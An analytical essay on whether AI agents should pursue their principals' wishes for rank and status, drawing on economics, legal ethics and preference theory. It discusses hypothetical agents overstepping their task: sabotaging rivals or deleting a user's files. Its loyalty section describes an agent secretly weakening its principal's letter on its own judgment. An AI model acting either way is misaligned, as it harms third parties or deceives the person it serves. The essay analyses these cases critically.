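# AI agents that serve their principals' wishes for status and relative standing

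## What it means to want standing, and when one person's gain is another's loss

Many human wishes are about how a person compares with others. Someone wants to finish first, win more admiration than a colleague, or own something the neighbours lack. People can now hand such wishes to an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions for somebody else, such as applying, bidding or negotiating. Suppose a woman looking for work tells her agent to make her application beat the others. She is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Her request is ordinary, but it sets no standard for the application to meet. It defines success entirely by other applicants' failure, so the agent can succeed by making her application better or by making the others worse.

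Suppose an applicant tells her AI agent to "beat the others." Does the agent harm the other applicants by faithfully carrying out her wish, and should it do so anyway? These questions are harder when every applicant's agent has the same instruction, since they cannot all succeed. The answers also depend a good deal on what she actually wants, which "beat the others" leaves unclear.

### Positional preferences and positional goods

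A positional preference is a preference about one's standing relative to others. A positional good is one that is worth more to its holder when fewer others have it or rank above the holder. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why economic growth disappoints people once it has met their basic needs. He never defined it precisely, and later writers have used it for different things.

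Hirsch divided the economy into a material part and a positional part. In the material part, output per worker can keep rising, so goods that only a few people can afford today may reach many people later. The positional part consists of things that growth cannot multiply in this way. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's concept as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term, unless quality falls. Examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land and leadership jobs. The limit on supply may be physical, since nobody can make another Rembrandt, or social. A status symbol pleases its owner because few people have one, so producing more of them destroys what the buyers were paying for. Hirsch attributed this to motives such as "envy, emulation and pride". An undiscovered beach also gets worse as more people reach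 it, but its visitors came for the quiet rather than to be ahead of others.

Robert Frank, the economist who has done the most with the idea since, defines positional goods by comparison instead of supply. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), he defines a positional good as one whose usefulness depends on how it compares with others in the same category. A suit, for example, is nice only by the standard of the suits around it. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank adds that goods are positional to different degrees, and illustrates this with two imaginary choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most people choose the smaller house, which is bigger than the neighbours'. The second is between four weeks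 of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, and most people choose the four weeks. Frank concludes that housing is a positional good and holiday time a nonpositional one.

The two concepts overlap at the top of any ranking, where the number of places is fixed. Only one house on the street can be the largest, for example. Elsewhere, a good can be positional in one sense but not the other. Housing in general is positional for Frank but not for Hirsch, because builders can put up more houses. Access to the seashore is positional for Hirsch even if everybody who wants it simply likes the sea. Tyssedal's conclusion, which matters for AI agents, is that wasteful competition can arise among people who do not care about status at all, because some things they want for ordinary reasons cannot be produced in greater numbers. In the woman's request, the job is scarce in Hirsch's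 sense, and the polish of her application is positional in Frank's, because its worth to her depends on how polished the other applications are.

### Four wishes behind one request

A principal may want to come first for its own sake, valuing either the rank itself or the status that goes with it, meaning how highly other people regard her. This wish is zero-sum by definition, at least if one counts places, because a list of ten applicants has only one first place and whoever moves up pushes someone else down.

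More likely she wants the job, and rank is only the way to get it. If the employer opened a second identical post, she would be happy to finish second. Her conflict with her rivals then comes from a shortage of posts and would ease if there were more of them. Tyssedal points out that even Hirsch's own label, "zero-sum", is only roughly right here, because when supply is nearly but not completely fixed, one person can sometimes obtain the good without taking it from another. Frank thinks much of what looks like status-seeking is instrumental in this way. In the American towns he has in mind, a cheaper house means a worse school, so parents who stretch to buy a house as expensive as other people's may feel no envy.

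Someone who wants standing may also want others to have less. Envy and spite are desires of this kind, and they set her against other people by definition, because they are satisfied by someone else's loss. They are not strictly zero-sum, however. Her pleasure may not be as large as the rival's loss, and a spiteful person will give up something of her own to see someone else suffer, which leaves both of them with less than before.

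Or she may want to write a good application. Ten applicants can all do that, so nobody has to lose. This wish is easy to confuse with a wish for rank because people often judge quality by comparison. Tyssedal gives the example of headphones that sound worse after their owner has tried a newer pair. The owner enjoys the music less but doesn't care how the headphones rank.

Changing the facts helps to distinguish these wishes. Adding a second post would satisfy an applicant who wants the job but do nothing for one who wants to be first. If misfortune strikes a candidate who already ranks below an applicant, neither the applicant's rank nor her chance of the job changes, so only spite or envy would give her a reason to be glad. An agent told only to "beat the others" has no way to determine which of these wishes its principal has.

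The claim that rank is zero-sum needs qualification. Hirsch defined positional competition as a zero-sum game in which "what winners win, losers lose". Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, objects that gains and losses in a zero-sum game must add up to exactly zero, which almost never happens when they are measured by what the prize is worth to people. In her example, Ana and Ben both seek the leadership of a political party. It is Ana's lifelong dream, while Ben is lukewarm, so if Ana wins, she gains more than Ben loses. Losses can also exceed gains, as when rich households build bigger houses for a little extra prestige and drive up prices until poorer ones have to leave the neighbourhood. Drissen argues that the strict claim holds at most for pure status, power or prestige, considered apart from any job or house, and that nobody ever gets status in that form. She prefers to call positional competition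 "win-lose".

Her objection is sound for welfare, but it doesn't change the fact that only one person can take first place. How much good or harm this does is a separate question, and many prizes also have a productive side. Donald Hirsch, looking back on his father's idea after 25 years in *Note Biografiche*, treats education as a mixed case. A degree helps its holder get ahead of people without one, but if a broadly educated workforce produces more, wider schooling can make everybody richer.

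### What happens if an agent copies the preference

Frank describes in words a person whose satisfaction depends on relative as well as absolute consumption. The simplest way to write this down for two people is

U1 = c1 + a(c1 − c2)

Here c1 is what the principal has, c2 is what her rival has, and U1 is how well things are going for the principal by her own judgment. Her weight on standing, a, is how much she values one unit of lead over the rival relative to one unit of her own income. If a is zero, she cares only about what she has, and if a is one, she values a unit of lead as much as a unit of income.

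Take a = 1, and suppose the agent has time for only one of two actions. It can add 10 to what the principal has, or destroy 30 of what the rival has. Adding 10 raises both c1 and the lead by 10, so it is worth 20 to the principal. Destroying 30 leaves c1 unchanged and raises the lead by 30, so it is worth 30. An agent that has copied only this function will choose to destroy the rival's 30. If the rival puts the same weight on standing, the two actions compare as follows.

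| Action | Change for principal (U1) | Change for rival (U2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to the principal | +20 | −10 | +10 |
| Take 30 from the rival | +30 | −60 | −30 |

The last column contains only the real quantities, 10 created and 30 destroyed, because the relative terms cancel when the two people's functions are added. The rival's function is U2 = c2 + a(c2 − c1), so a(c1 − c2) and a(c2 − c1) sum to zero and c1 + c2 remains. The terms cancel because one person is behind by exactly as much as the other is ahead. If each agent spends 5 trying to get ahead, both principals end up 5 poorer and neither leads. Economists model races like this as contests, in which everyone spends effort but only some win the prize.

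The result in the example depends on the numbers. Destroying an amount y beats creating an amount x when a·y is greater than (1 + a)·x. With a = 1, the rival's loss has to be more than twice the gain that the principal forgoes. With a = 0.5 it has to be more than three times as large, so 10 against 30 is a tie, and with a = 0.1 it has to be more than eleven times as large. Under this function, a principal who cares only slightly about rank will therefore rarely have reason to prefer destruction. But for any a above zero, a large enough loss to the rival would outweigh a given gain to the principal, and an agent that can easily do damage might find a way to cause such a loss.

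The cancellation also requires the two weights to be equal. If they differ, the sum is c1 + c2 + (a1 − a2)(c1 − c2). Suppose the principal has a weight of 2 and the rival a weight of 0. Destroying 30 of what the rival has then raises the principal's satisfaction by 60 and lowers the rival's by 30, so anyone who simply adds up everyone's satisfaction would favor the destruction. This is a worse version of the Ana and Ben case. To expect wishes for standing to cancel out in the total, one has to assume that people hold them about equally strongly and that their satisfactions can be measured on one scale.

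Measuring how large a is for real people takes surveys and experiments, and Frank's two choices are weaker evidence about it than they seem. On this formula, a person takes the smaller house in the poorer neighbourhood if a is above one third, and takes the four weeks of holiday if a is below two thirds, so somebody with a weight of one half on both goods would give both majority answers. The contrast between housing and holidays may well be real, but these choices do not establish it, because choosing higher relative standing means giving up half of the holiday but only a quarter of the house.

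A deeper problem is that the formula treats every way of getting ahead as equally good. Someone who picks the 3,000-square-foot house has shown that she would give something up to be ahead, but not that she would burn down part of a neighbour's house. Most people who like to win would be horrified at the suggestion. An agent could learn from her choices exactly how much weight she puts on standing and still misunderstand what she wants, because it would not know which methods she would accept.

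### Direct and social alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want, but this definition doesn't specify who "we" are. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects.

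They illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system does this, but it also makes politics more polarised. The same software can be a failure of either kind, depending on how Mark responds. If the polarisation dismays him, he gave the system too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is social.

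The same goes for the agent that takes 30 from the rival. If the principal would be appalled, the function it copied misstated her wishes, and a better agent would have asked her what she wanted or guessed it. But she may be pleased, in which case the agent is perfectly aligned with her and the rival is still 30 worse off. Better methods of finding out what principals want would fix the first case, but in the second they would make the agent more efficient at harming the rival.

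Wishes for standing set direct alignment against social alignment in a different way from Mark's story. Korinek and Balwit observe that direct alignment takes other people into account only as far as the operator is altruistic, and that a perfect altruist's system would also be socially aligned. In the formula, an altruist puts a positive weight on c2 and an indifferent operator puts none. Mark is indifferent, and he tolerates polarisation as a by-product. The principal who wants a lead puts a weight of −a on what her rival has, so serving her more faithfully means counting the rival's losses as successes.

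An agent can be socially aligned and still beat others. Korinek and Balwit discuss two corporations whose AI systems compete for market share. Each imposes large losses on the other, but they count the systems as socially aligned at the level of society, provided that the competition benefits consumers and the firms obey the law. A socially aligned system produces the balance of good and bad effects that society would choose, though they accept that society has no settled choice on many questions. They do not discuss wishes for relative standing, and it isn't obvious whether an agent serving such wishes would count as socially aligned. Competition between firms benefits their customers, but two neighbours competing for the larger house have no customers to benefit.

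### Losing and being wronged

Making someone worse off is different from wronging them. A person is worse off if they end up with less than they would otherwise have had. To wrong someone is to violate a claim they hold against others, such as a claim that nobody lie about them or tamper with their work. If the agent writes a better covering letter for its principal and a rival loses the job as a result, the rival is worse off, perhaps badly, but he had a claim only to a fair reading of his application, not to the job. If the agent forges a damaging reference about him, it wrongs him, even if he would have come last anyway and so is no worse off.

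Economists use the term "externality" both for harms that wrong someone and for harms that may not. Korinek and Balwit say that an externality exists when an AI system affects others without their agreement and without compensation. Their examples include deceiving consumers, which is plainly a wrong, and lowering wages by displacing workers, which may not be. A positional externality is the loss of relative standing that one person's gain imposes on others without their consent, and it usually involves no wrong. Frank describes job candidates who start wearing expensive tailored suits to interviews. The other candidates look shabbier by comparison and have to spend more to keep up. Once everyone has done so, each has the same chance as before and less money. Nobody lied or cheated, and the candidates might all agree that they would be better off with some limit on this spending.

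To decide whether a harm of this sort justifies interference, Frank uses John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Frank thinks many positional externalities meet this test because they do tangible harm and don't merely hurt feelings. He adds that meeting it is necessary but not sufficient, since liberal societies permit many harms, such as insults, when preventing them would do more damage. In an invented example, some people would pay up to $1,000 for the right to wear purple shirts, and others would pay up to $2,000 never to see one. A ban looks efficient on those figures, but Frank doubts that they settle the question, because a general freedom to choose one's clothes has value beyond this case and the offended may get used to purple.

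Frank also borrows the economist Ronald Coase's idea that such harms run in both directions. A noisy factory harms the doctor next door, but silencing it harms the factory's owner. Rank is a pure case of this, because keeping Ana down so that Ben does not fall behind takes from her exactly as many places as it saves for him. When the harm is only psychological, Frank is inclined to leave the person who suffers it to adjust, partly because doing otherwise might invite complaints. He is much less willing to do so when falling behind means a worse school for one's children.

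The forged reference is therefore the easy case, since forging it would be wrong for the principal to do herself and using an agent does not make it better. The suits are a harder case because the harm comes from many people doing permissible things, and an agent that polishes applications for every candidate speeds up the same process. There are four views on what should happen in such cases. The first is that an agent should serve its principal's wish for standing like any other lawful aim, because her ends are her own business and the law and the rules of the competition protect her rivals. The second is that the agent should leave out the part of the wish that only other people's losses could satisfy. The third is that the agent should look past the wish to what is good for the principal, because coming first may do her little good. The fourth is that the contests should change rather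 than the agent, because the harm comes from handing out valuable things by rank.

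## The view that an agent should pursue its principal's standing like any other aim

The simplest view is that if a woman tells her agent to "beat the others", the agent should try. On this view, it should not decide whether she ought to care about rank, just as an agent booking her flights does not decide whether she deserves a holiday. It should work out what she wants, pursue it competently and keep to the limits that apply to any other task.

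### Who decides what is worth wanting

Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most AI agents to act as proxies for people. Their examples include agents that refine résumés, compete for scarce places in education and employment, and obtain tickets to popular events. They accept that such help may disadvantage rivals, but they don't fault the agent for this. They think the moral question is whether the human ambitions behind the help harmonize or conflict with other people's.

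That moves the question to the woman's ambition without answering it, but there are good reasons to leave the question with her. An agent that disapproved of rank-seeking would often misjudge it. For instance, it might think the parents in Frank's example were showing off when they stretched to buy a house for the sake of the school. Its disapproval would also mostly handicap people who have nobody else to turn to, since an applicant from a well-connected family can get the same help from a relative or a paid coach who asks no questions.

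A developer who builds a popular agent that refuses to help people show off makes that choice for millions of users, and so has far more power than someone who refuses to help one friend. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, warn that companies can use alignment techniques to limit users' freedom, and can enforce their rules in advance whether or not those rules are legitimate.

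An agent can defer to its principal without taking her words literally. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Those rules require an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask her. An agent told to "beat the others" has good reason to ask, because the instruction could express many different wishes.

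The harder case is a principal who answers clearly and wants something petty. A standard example in legal ethics is a client who asks for a will disinheriting her children because they opposed the Vietnam War. Some philosophers think the lawyer should refuse. On the present view, he may tell her that she is making a mistake, but should then draft the will because the money is hers. Others hold a different view, that an agent should filter out envy and spite.

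### Losing a fair competition

The woman's authority over her own aims would matter little if her rivals had a right not to lose. Mill admits in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination "reaps benefit from the loss of others, from their wasted exertion and their disappointment". But he denies that the losers have any legal or moral right to be spared this kind of suffering. He thinks society should interfere only when someone wins by means that it is against the general interest to permit, and he names fraud, treachery and force.

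This matches the distinction between losing and being wronged. But Mill's reasoning supports rank-seeking less than his conclusion does. He defends competition for its benefits to society, not as a private matter. In the next paragraph he calls trade "a social act" within society's jurisdiction, and he defends free trade because it provides cheap goods of good quality. He defends competition for posts similarly, arguing that it is better for mankind in general if people pursue their aims without being held back by the disappointment of others.

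Mill offers no argument for this beyond "common admission". It is plausible for examinations, which identify capable people and give everyone a reason to study. But if a contest produced only wasted effort, his reason for tolerating it would no longer apply. He also says that such conflicts often arise from bad social institutions, but are unavoidable while those institutions last.

Mill argues that if people may do something, others may advise them to do it, but he limits this to conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it, and competing for a post also affects the other candidates. He also hesitates over advisers who make a living by promoting what society regards as an evil. His example is the keeper of a gambling house, and he declines to decide whether the law should punish the keeper but not the gambler. The comparison with helping job applicants is loose, since looking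 for work is not a vice. It is closer for a company that sells two neighbours the means to outdo each other, because the company profits whoever wins.

### Lawyers, coaches and agent advocates

People already pay others to take their side. Interview coaches prepare their clients without worrying about the other candidates, and lawyers do something similar with higher stakes. The best-known defence of lawyers who take sides in this way is "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976), by the legal scholar Charles Fried. Fried asks whether a good lawyer can be a good person, given that lawyers spend their skill on one client when others may need it more, and sometimes help that client against people who are in the right.

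Fried answers that a lawyer is a "special-purpose friend" who adopts the client's interests as her own in dealings with the legal system. We don't expect a friend to divide her attention according to need. Fried writes, in a passage quoted in Kennedy's (2025) tribute to him, that justice is not everything and that "we are entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" for whomever we choose.

He also argues that because law is complicated, people who cannot find out what it permits lose freedoms it formally gives them. In his view, a lawyer who refused to help a client with something lawful merely because she disliked it would be imposing a restriction that no legislature had passed.

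The argument from friendship applies poorly to AI agents. A human lawyer has limited time and a life of her own, and Fried defends her right to decide whom to care about. It is hard to see what concern an AI agent would be reserving for particular people, and one AI system can "befriend" all ten applicants in an afternoon. The argument from the client applies much better. People with well-placed relatives tend to know the unwritten rules of hiring, and an agent can explain them to everybody else.

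Kapoor and colleagues want people to have something close to Fried's lawyer when they are online. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between the sides. They expect most early agents to be platform agents, go-betweens that technology companies control and design for their own benefit. They would prefer agent advocates, which act only in the user's interests and could run on her own hardware or in a private cloud.

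Suppose the woman's agent belonged to a jobs website that also charged employers for advertising. The agent could steer her towards the vacancies that earned the website most, and it might have information about the lowest salary she would accept. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who can deal with each other only through a self-interested go-between are subject to its arbitrary power, but escape it if each has a faithful representative.

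This is a strong argument for loyalty against the platform, but a much weaker one for loyalty against other applicants, who have no such power over her. Kapoor and colleagues concede that agent advocates do not address collective action problems, in which choices that are sensible for each person leave everyone worse off, but add that advocates don't necessarily make these problems worse. That seems optimistic for contests over rank, because a good advocate makes it easier to enter a contest and to keep up with the others. They suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents, which might reduce the risk of an arms race. That could help in a negotiation, where either side can walk away, but an applicant cannot stop others from competing with her.

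### Three requests

People who defend this view accept that an agent must obey the law, tell the truth and not sabotage anyone. How much these limits rule out depends on the request. Experiments can test whether agents actually keep to honest means when they compete.

If a job applicant asks her agent to polish her application, it should do so. A rival who loses to her clearer prose still gets the fair reading he was entitled to. The agent may improve her sentence about studying accounting for two years, but it may not claim that those years earned her a qualification. Using AI help secretly is cheating if the employer forbids it.

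Now suppose she asks for discrediting facts about the leading rival. The agent learns from accurate public records that he once went bankrupt and has lost his licence to practise medicine. A lawyer might use either fact to cross-examine a witness, but the witness would hear the accusation and could answer it, with a judge to keep order. A job applicant has no such protection when someone sends the facts to the employer in an anonymous email, and he may never learn why he was rejected.

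One test is whether the woman would have reason to report the fact if she were not competing with him. She would if he were about to treat patients without a licence. She would have no reason to report an old bankruptcy that had no bearing on the job, except to bring him down. A ban on sabotage should cover that case, even though the fact is true and using it may be legal. Someone who thinks the law is the only limit would have to let the agent send the information if doing so were legal.

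Her third request is to flood the office with applications. If the agent uses invented names, this is fraud, and if it sends rubbish so that nobody reaches the rivals' applications, it is sabotage. The case is harder if the office has sixty vacancies, she would take any of them, and the agent sends a carefully written application for each in her own name. A person could do this too, but most would give up long before the sixtieth. Each application is lawful, truthful and not meant to obstruct anybody. Yet if many agents do the same, the staff have to hurry, and the other applicants lose the fair reading they had a claim to.

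Mill's criterion covers more than the fraud, treachery and force he lists. Mass applications involve none of these, but they could still be a means of success that it is against the general interest to permit. A defender of the view can reply that the employer should limit each person to one application, and that the agent must then respect the limit. This is reasonable when somebody runs the contest and can set rules, but nobody does when two neighbours compete over whose house people admire more.

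### Limits that developers set

Two large developers have published the limits they want their own systems to observe. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to be of real help to its users, to anyone else it acts for and to society, without doing anything unsafe, unethical or deceptive. The company compares this to being a person who has good personal values and is also extremely good at their job.

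That leaves plenty of room for taking a user's side, but "unethical" rules out more than "illegal", and Anthropic does not treat competence as a substitute for good values. The commentator thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, also quotes Anthropic as wanting the standard of honesty to be "substantially higher" than the one in many standard views of ethics. Many people would not mind if a human negotiator bluffed about having another offer, but an agent that met Anthropic's standard presumably would not do so.

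The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company's models should behave, combining fixed rules at the highest level of authority with defaults that developers or users can override. One risk it describes is that an assistant misunderstands a task and pursues the wrong goal, as when a user asks it to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. The remedy is to follow the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take precedence. An agent that took "beat the others" as permission to damage them would be making the same sort of mistake. If the principal did intend damage, the fixed rules would have to prevent it.

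OpenAI also acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk from AI. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company wants broad access to AI, so that the benefits do not go only to a few. Broad access would make competition between applicants fairer. But when ten people want one post, giving them all equally good agents removes the advantage each hoped to gain. Both companies' approaches resemble a lawyer's professional code more than an instruction to do whatever the client wants, and both leave open how an agent should treat a request that is honest and lawful but benefits only the user.

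### When a contest excuses its contestants

The comparison with lawyers faces a serious objection. In "The Adversary System Excuse" (1983), the philosopher David Luban asks what entitles lawyers to do things for clients that would be wrong for anyone else, such as making a truthful witness look like a liar. The usual answer is that the adversary system requires it, but Luban replies that this excuse can be no better than the system itself.

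In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban sets out what a lawyer must show to justify a harmful act by appeal to her role. The act must follow from a duty of the role, the role must need that duty, the institution must need the role, and the institution must do enough good to justify the whole arrangement. Luban thinks the adversary system has a strong justification in criminal defence, because it protects individuals against a powerful state. In ordinary civil disputes, he defends it only on the grounds that it works about as well as the alternatives and would be hard to replace. He doesn't think such a modest defence can excuse serious harm to other people.

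Arthur Applbaum adds, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), that giving an act a professional name does not change what it does to its victim. He imagines a defence by Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the monarchy and then the revolutionaries who overthrew it. Sanson's appeal to professional duty is suspicious because he can make it whichever regime he serves. If the executions were wrong, his professionalism did not make them right. A lawyer who misleads a jury has likewise deceived people, even if her profession calls it advocacy.

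Joseph Heath makes a similar case about markets in "An Adversarial Ethic for Business" (2007). Firms treat each other in ways that would be objectionable among colleagues, for instance by trying to take each other's customers. Heath thinks this is permissible because market competition leads to lower prices and better products, so the permission covers only tactics that contribute to such results. A firm may win by making a better product but not by hiding a defect, even if hiding it is legal.

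Competition for jobs does fairly well by this standard because good applications help employers find able people. A race purely for status does badly. Suppose two collectors tell their agents to build the more admired collection of watches, and neither cares about watches except as a means of coming first. If they put equal weight on standing, the winner's gain cancels out the loser's loss, and nothing offsets the money and effort spent. Some races for status do have useful by-products. Runners entertain a crowd, and scientists who want credit may publish sooner. But these benefits justify only the tactics that help produce them. Some people also enjoy competing, which is a good enough reason for a race when everybody has chosen to take part.

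A defender's best reply is that people need an excuse only for acts that would otherwise be wrong. Making a truthful witness look like a liar requires an excuse, but buying a watch or helping somebody choose one does not. The lack of a purpose therefore doesn't forbid an agent from helping either collector, though it does remove any special permission that an adversary might claim. The agent may treat the other collector as any decent stranger would, but it may not bluff him or search his past for something embarrassing on the ground that rivals do such things. This reply seems right, and a narrower form of the view survives. The reply does not address harm that accumulates from innocent acts, such as each candidate buying a better suit.

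### Loyalty and trust

Kolt objects to this kind of loyalty itself. The law expects traditional agents to show what an English judge called "single-minded loyalty". Kolt observes that AI agents don't show it towards their users by default, partly because companies build them for profit, but he does not think developers should aim for it. Malicious people could use a perfectly loyal agent for harm. Even when its user means no harm, an agent running an online shop might discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods that damage the environment. Kolt thinks agents should promote a wider range of interests and values, though he leaves open whose interests those should be and how to measure them.

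Kolt is also one of the three authors who argue for agent advocates that act exclusively for their users. That argument is mostly consistent with Kolt's objection, because it concerns conflicts between users and platforms, while the objection concerns conflicts between users and everyone else their agents affect. An agent could refuse to serve the platform against the woman's interests and still observe limits on what it does to her rivals.

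The strongest reply to Kolt is about trust, and much of it comes from his own legal sources. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, whom he quotes, explains that the law of loyalty allows people to act as if their agents were trustworthy. That law also stops an agent from using gaps in its instructions to benefit a third party without the principal's consent. Lina Khan and David Pozen, whom Kolt also cites, warn that a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act for another) "with sharply opposed loyalties teeters on the edge of contradiction".

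Suppose the woman tells her agent that illness explains a gap in her career. The agent decides that a rival with three children needs the job more, so it writes the woman a slightly weaker letter. She would probably never find out, but if she thought the agent might do this, she would rightly stop confiding in it. An agent free to weigh strangers' interests would then lose the information it needs to be useful.

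This is a good argument against secret weighing, but not against limits the woman knows about in advance. Clients trust lawyers even though lawyers owe duties to the court, because those duties are public. An agent can tell her it won't send the email about her rival's bankruptcy and then do its best with her letter. Kolt himself suggests a duty to tell users about facts that might create a conflict of interest.

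Known limits work less well when the trouble comes from the number of agents. Each of the ten applicants could have an honest and loyal agent from the same company, which would then collect ten fees for advantages that largely cancel out. Law firms have rules about acting for opposing clients, but a coach may prepare several candidates for the same post, and it isn't obvious whether such a company is more like the law firm or the coach. Kolt considers competition between one company's customers a problem that developers still have to address.

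## The view that wishes for others to do worse should not count

An agent can be loyal to its principal without adopting every wish she has. On this view, the woman's agent should write her the best letter it can but place no value on her rivals' failure in itself. If she would enjoy seeing one of them humiliated, the agent should ignore that enjoyment when it compares plans.

The idea comes from a problem in utilitarianism, the theory that the best policy is the one that leaves people best off in total. Many utilitarians measure how well off people are by how much they get what they want, but some people want cruel things. The political philosopher Robert Goodin observed in *Laundering preferences* (1986) that anyone who looks only at amounts of satisfaction cannot distinguish feeding a starving man from indulging his sadism.

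### Harsanyi's reason

The economist John Harsanyi responded to this problem in a 1977 essay, "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour". Under his principle of "preference autonomy", a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him. Harsanyi allowed a correction for mistakes, counting what the person would want if he knew the facts and reasoned carefully. But someone can know all the facts, think clearly and still want his neighbour to suffer. Harsanyi therefore excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total even when they remain after this correction.

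Harsanyi argues that a stranger's wants should matter to us because of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". His hunger and ambition count as much as anyone else's. The legal scholar Howard Chang discusses this argument in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000).

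Harsanyi was writing about how to judge policies for a whole society, whereas an agent with one principal is not adding up everyone's wants. His reason still applies fairly well to the agent, because it concerns what one person can ask of a helper. But it shows only that nobody has to assist spite, not that assisting it is wrong. Someone who holds the previous view could reply that an agent's duty comes from its instructions, not from goodwill. Answering that reply requires considering the harm to the rival. If the principal's pleasure in the rival's loss has no weight, nothing offsets that loss, so even a small loss is a reason to refuse.

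Some utilitarians think they can count wishes for others to do worse and still reach decent conclusions. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that in real life a persecutor's satisfaction will practically never exceed his victims' suffering. Chang replies that however mild each persecutor's satisfaction is, the total will outweigh the victims' suffering if there are enough persecutors and few enough victims. Hare thought the necessary ratio of persecutors to victims would be unrealistic, but it seems less so when a million people online can each take slight pleasure in one person's disgrace.

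Courts already exclude some wishes from their decisions. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a case Chang cites, the United States Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court said that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". An agent that filtered out its principal's spite would follow a similar rule, declining to act on the feeling without trying to cure it.

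### Personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. His example is a white applicant to a law school that excludes black people. The applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

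Dworkin wanted utilitarians to count only personal preferences. If they also count external ones, he argued, a person's prospects depend on how much other people like or respect him as well as on their competing claims to scarce things. He called this "double counting". H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, suggested that leaving out external preferences would be "undercounting", since it disregards part of what some people want. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove. He would instead exclude external preferences because a procedure designed to show everyone equal concern should not count wishes that some people receive less of it. Goodin argues similarly that deciding to add up people's preferences already limits which ones can go into the sum. He calls these exclusions "input filters".

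Dworkin's filter removes kind wishes along with cruel ones. An agent that applied it strictly would ignore its principal's hope that her sister finds work. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who would count every preference, give the example of an opera singer who performs because she likes pleasing an audience and would not do it for the fee alone. If her concern for the audience doesn't count, she should stay at home. Harsanyi counted such altruistic wishes in 1977 but later adopted Dworkin's position. Chang lets moral and altruistic concerns count when they shape how someone wants to live her own life, but not when they are wishes about how others should fare.

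A wish for rank is hard to classify as personal or external. "I want to be first" sounds personal and "I want nobody above me" sounds external, but they describe the same wish. Chang points out that Dworkin never defines a "good", and that a broad enough definition would make any external preference a personal one. Whether the woman's wish for first place counts therefore depends on whether one calls a rank a good, and Dworkin's distinction doesn't answer that.

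His law-school example also shows a limit of any filter on motives. The applicant who only wants a better chance passes the test, although the policy he supports is as unjust as before. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to get its principal the job could still use a forged reference.

### Russell's formula

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), applies Harsanyi's idea to AI. He thinks machines should pursue human preferences, remain uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from behaviour. He imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves Alice and Bob by maximising the sum of their utilities, where each person's utility is how well things go for them by their own judgment.

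Alice and Bob each have some intrinsic well-being, wA and wB, which consists of things like warmth and safety that are good without any comparison. Alice also has a caring factor, C, for how much Bob's well-being matters to her. If C is negative, she is happier when he does worse, even if nothing in her life changes. Russell calls this "negative altruism" and distinguishes it from ordinary selfishness, in which Alice takes from Bob only to have more herself.

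He thinks negative altruism comes less from sadism than from envy, which is unhappiness at being behind, and from what he calls pride, which is happiness at being ahead. With E for envy and P for pride, his formula is

UA = wA + C·wB − E(wB − wA) + P(wA − wB)

Collecting the terms gives

UA = (1 + E + P)wA + (C − E − P)wB

Suppose C is 0.2, E is 0.3 and P is 0.4. Alice's utility is then 1.7 times her own well-being minus 0.5 times Bob's. If Bob's well-being falls by 10, her utility rises by 5. It would rise by the same amount if she felt no envy or pride but had a caring factor of −0.5, which is plain malice. Envy and pride therefore lower the weight of Bob's well-being in her utility, just as malice does. The formula in the first section is the special case in which C is zero and the weight on standing, a, equals E + P.

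Russell illustrates the strength of such feelings with a story he heard from the economist Jeffrey Sachs. After a flood in Bangladesh, Sachs offered his sympathy to a farmer who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children. The farmer said he was quite happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. A single second-hand anecdote is weak evidence of how common such feelings are.

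Russell agrees with Harsanyi that designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against malice. He then raises the proposal that Robbie should also give "little or no weight" to pride and envy, but doubts it. In the slides for one of his talks, *Provably Beneficial AI*, he is blunter: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)".

If standing has even a small weight, a large enough loss to Bob is still worth causing, so only a weight of zero removes this reason to harm him. Chang makes the same point about prejudice, where discounting bigots' preferences only raises the number of bigots needed to outweigh a minority.

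### What happens to contented people

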